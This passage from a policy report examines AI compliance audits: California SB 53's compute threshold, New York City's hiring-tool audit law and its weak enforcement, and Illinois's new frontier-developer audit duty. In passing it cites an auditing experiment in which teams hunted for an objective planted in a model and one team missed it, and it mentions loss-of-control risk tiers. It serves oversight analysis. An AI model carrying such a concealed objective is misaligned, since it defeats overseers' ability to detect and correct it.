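Both methods need facts that leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish, as the 2025 transparency index found. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the training compute of these companies' 2026 models from indirect evidence, such as benchmark scores or comparisons with models whose training compute is known. These estimates may be accurate to within a factor of about ten, which is too imprecise to show whether a model near the threshold is covered.

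The compute threshold affects the dispute over OpenAI's release reports. The company accepts that SB 53 applies to it, but its framework doesn't list the models that crossed the threshold. If OpenAI trained one of the GPT-5.6 releases with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it didn't owe an SB 53 release report for that model. The statements Forlini quotes don't mention training compute, so outsiders can't rule this out.

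The Legislature anticipated the problem and required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, and whether a developer can determine this before training begins.

Outsiders could easily check a threshold based on benchmark scores once a model was on sale, but a developer couldn't know its model's scores in advance, and outsiders couldn't test a model that the company kept for itself. A developer can plan how much training compute it will use, but outsiders can't see the amount. California could keep SB 53's compute threshold and require every company near it to report its training compute to the state. An auditor could then compare the reported figure with the company's records of how many chips it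 ran and for how long.

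## Mandatory audits in New York City and Illinois

The California legislature removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before passing it. Illinois enacted one for large frontier developers in July 2026, with audits starting in 2028. Nobody yet knows how well those audits will work, but New York City has required outside audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and researchers and state officials have studied the results.

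### What the hiring audits measure

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for sex and race bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Those candidates may request a different process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an alternative.

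The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

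US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool without violating this law.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes a search for these audits by 155 trained students in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Emails to the employers turned up two audits that the students had missed.

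Many employers seem to have ignored the law, but these numbers don't prove that any of them did, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a company that counts a program's résumé score as 40% of its decision and two other criteria as 30% each needs an audit. A company that uses the same program but counts the score as 30% and an interview as 70% doesn't. Rejected applicants get the same email from both companies, so they can't tell which one needed an audit.

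Outsiders therefore cannot see how much weight an employer gives to a score, and the employer alone decides whether that weight brings its tool under the law. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit does not show whether the employer obeyed the law. The survey found that 14 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City had posted an audit. That is consistent with full compliance if only those 14 used a covered tool, and with compliance by only about one in ten covered employers if half of the 267 used one.

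Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that changed its behaviour because of the law from one that ignored it.

Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which audit firms described clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These employers had a financial reason not to post. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue or could attract federal regulators, while the city's fines come to at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

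### What the published audits left out

If employers withhold bad results, the published ones will look too good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two findings are compatible because one audit contains many ratios.

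Missing demographic data can also change the impact ratio. In the example above, suppose the tool had assessed another 20 people whose sex the employer didn't know. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. If all were women whom it advanced, the ratio would be 1. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.8 when the full data would show a serious disparity or none.

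In 83% of the audits, the employer or vendor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. For the audits that disclosed the number of these applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure was 28% if these applicants were assumed to come from the same mix of groups as the others.

Another difficulty is that impact ratios are unstable for small groups. In the city's example, a tool advances 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. Advancing one more would have raised it to about 0.90. The rules let auditors omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids publishing such unstable ratios. The summary must still give the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, but readers have to compare the rates themselves. Auditors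 omitted a fifth of the ratios in the earlier survey under this rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

Some audits hardly tested the tool. Auditors may use invented test data when real data is scarce, and a few auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is. Several employers may also pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants.

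### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

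The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditors' independence. Since all 32 had published an audit, neither check could show how many other employers should have published one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had mostly waited for complaints, which it blamed on limited resources, and applicants seldom know enough to complain. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. However, DLA Piper gives the same main figures.

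### What Illinois requires from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to make them hire an outside auditor. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

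The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally called, copies much of SB 53, including its thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The annual audit has these rules:

- The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of hiring specialists in the safety of frontier models.
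- The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking.
- The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest.
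- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

Under the Act, the developer still writes the safety framework that the auditor checks. The Act is therefore only partly an example of the shift that the law firm Cooley (2026) sees, from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. OpenAI's current framework, for instance, covers internal models "in some cases". If an auditor found that OpenAI had assessed two internal models and skipped ten, it would have to conclude that the company had followed its framework.

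The audit is also limited to the Act's section on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would examine incident reporting only as far as the developer's own framework describes how it handles incidents.

### Which New York failures the text prevents

| Failure in New York | What the Illinois Act does about it | What could still go wrong |
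|---|---|---|
| Employers decided whether their use of a tool was covered | Bases coverage on training compute and revenue, and has the state list developers that file a yearly statement | A developer that doesn't file can claim that its models are below the compute threshold |
| Some employers kept their audits private | Requires publication, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The developer makes the redactions |
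| Some employers or auditors posted a new audit over the old one | Sends a copy of each redacted report to two state bodies | The state doesn't have to keep a public archive |
| Employers' auditors often had no access to the software vendor's systems | Places the duty on the developer, which has the records | The developer and the auditor may disagree about what is "reasonably necessary" |
| The city waited for complaints and lacked resources | Delivers the reports to officials and charges developers for the cost of administration | Officials must review incident reports but have no similar duty for audits |

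The first row shows the most important improvement. Once a company is on the state's list, it must be audited every year, however it uses its models, so a missing audit is good evidence of a breach. Outsiders still can't measure training compute, but the law covers so few companies that an official could ask each one likely to be covered for its records. New York City has far too many employers for an official to check each one this way.

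Redactions are a more serious weakness. As under SB 53, a developer may remove trade secrets and security matters from what it publishes. In Illinois, even officials who ask for the audit report are entitled only to the redacted version, and the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether the redactions were justified.

### A register, resident evaluators and levels of assurance

Illinois mostly lets developers decide who is a competent auditor. In September 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as creating a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the bill would set minimum standards for audits under other state laws. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a version from before the bill became law,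 which prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure and had a state agency manage reports of misconduct.

A register could make it harder for a careless auditor to move from one client to the next, but a working system would also need to require audits. SB 53 doesn't require them, so a frontier developer in California can avoid registered auditors by not hiring an auditor at all. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but has no register for them to choose from.

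In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, chief executive Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An annual auditor usually learns about a problem afterwards, whereas an evaluator working inside OpenAI might have questioned its decision on 27 June to let the ExploitGym test continue. Because these promises are voluntary, each company can decide whom to admit and when to end their access.

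"Audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of queries to years of close inspection. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much an auditor's conclusion is worth. The first two show how much the work can vary:

| | Level 1, limited assurance | Level 2, moderate assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Typically a few weeks | At least several months |
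| Access to models | API access to several versions and settings | Grey-box access, and permission to remove and examine every safeguard |
| Access to the company | A limited amount of non-public information about one system | Internal safety documents, staff interviews, records of past incidents, and samples of training data and logs |

At level 2, the auditor also sees records of how the company allocated its computing power. These could reveal a large training run that the company had not mentioned, such as one for an internal research model.

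The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level of access. One auditor could argue that it needs level 2 access to find out whether a developer followed its framework. Another could read the company's documents, interview two managers and sign the report. Both might meet the Act's requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", because the Act doesn't name any.

### Independence when the developer pays

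A developer that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one. The ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this problem. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years. If it reports a serious deviation in the first year, it still receives that year's fee but may lose the next four, worth $4 million. The developer has reason to replace the auditor, because breaking its own framework violates the Act and the auditor's report would give the Attorney General a case.

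This worry has a precedent in air pollution, where studies cited by Wright and colleagues found false data from both regulated companies and the outside auditors they used. The Illinois rules are weaker than New York's in one respect. New York disqualifies anyone who helped to develop or distribute the tool, but the Illinois Act doesn't explicitly prevent a consultant who helped to write a developer's framework from auditing it later, as long as neither has a financial interest in the other at the time of the audit.

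The Act makes auditors name their staff and disclose conflicts of interest. Publishing this information helps, and auditors have reputations to protect, but readers can't recognise a lenient audit if they don't know what the auditor missed. It would be better for the state to assign auditors from a register like California's and pay them out of fees from developers. Illinois already charges developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it has a way to collect the money. It could also have a second auditor repeat a sample of the work.

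### Scarce experts and protected secrets

Few people know enough to audit a frontier model, and AI companies want to hire many of them. Even skilled examiners with deep access may fail, as one of the four teams did in the experiment with a planted objective. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found 11 audit firms at work within about 16 months of the law's start, which suggests that a legal duty can quickly create a market for auditors. But they also found basic errors, including selection rates that didn't match the numbers in the same table.

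The shortage matters less if the law covers few companies. If ten developers each needed eight specialists for three months, the audits would take 20 person-years annually, which is small for a national profession. Finding 80 suitable people at the same time would be hard, though, so Illinois might do better to spread the audits over the year. Officials need expertise too, and the Comptroller criticised New York's department for reviewing audits without consulting the city's technology office.

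Developers also worry that auditors will leak model weights, trade secrets or details of dangerous capabilities. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended the bill after Anthropic and others raised concerns about auditors' qualifications and proprietary information. The resulting rules let a developer keep everything on its own premises. The METR and Redwood investigators worked partly at OpenAI's offices, which shows that outsiders can examine sensitive records on site.

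The same rules can also obstruct an audit. An auditor can't compare thousands of log entries with a safety framework from memory. A developer that forbids notes could, for example, let the auditor keep them on a computer that never leaves the building. If the developer refuses a reasonable arrangement, the auditor could describe the restriction when it reports what information it reviewed.

### What a clean audit would mean

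The public may take an audit as proof of things the auditor did not test. Local Law 144 requires employers only to measure and publish impact ratios, but when it took effect, some news outlets reported that employers would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". In another audit, the auditor used only invented test data and marked every result in green.

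In Illinois, a finding that a developer "substantially complied" could mislead people in the same way. It would not show that the developer's framework was strict or its models safe, but customers who read only the summary may not realise this.

This is a good reason to describe audits accurately, but a weaker reason to have no audits. Without an audit, readers have only the developer's statement that it followed its framework. Even a narrow audit could have checked whether OpenAI assigned GPT-6 Astra a risk tier for loss of control, which outsiders could not tell from the system card.

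Illinois could reduce the risk of false reassurance by requiring the published summary to state the assurance level, the time the auditor spent, the models the auditor examined and any access requests the developer refused. Readers would then know, for instance, if an auditor had spent three weeks reviewing documents and never queried the company's unreleased models.
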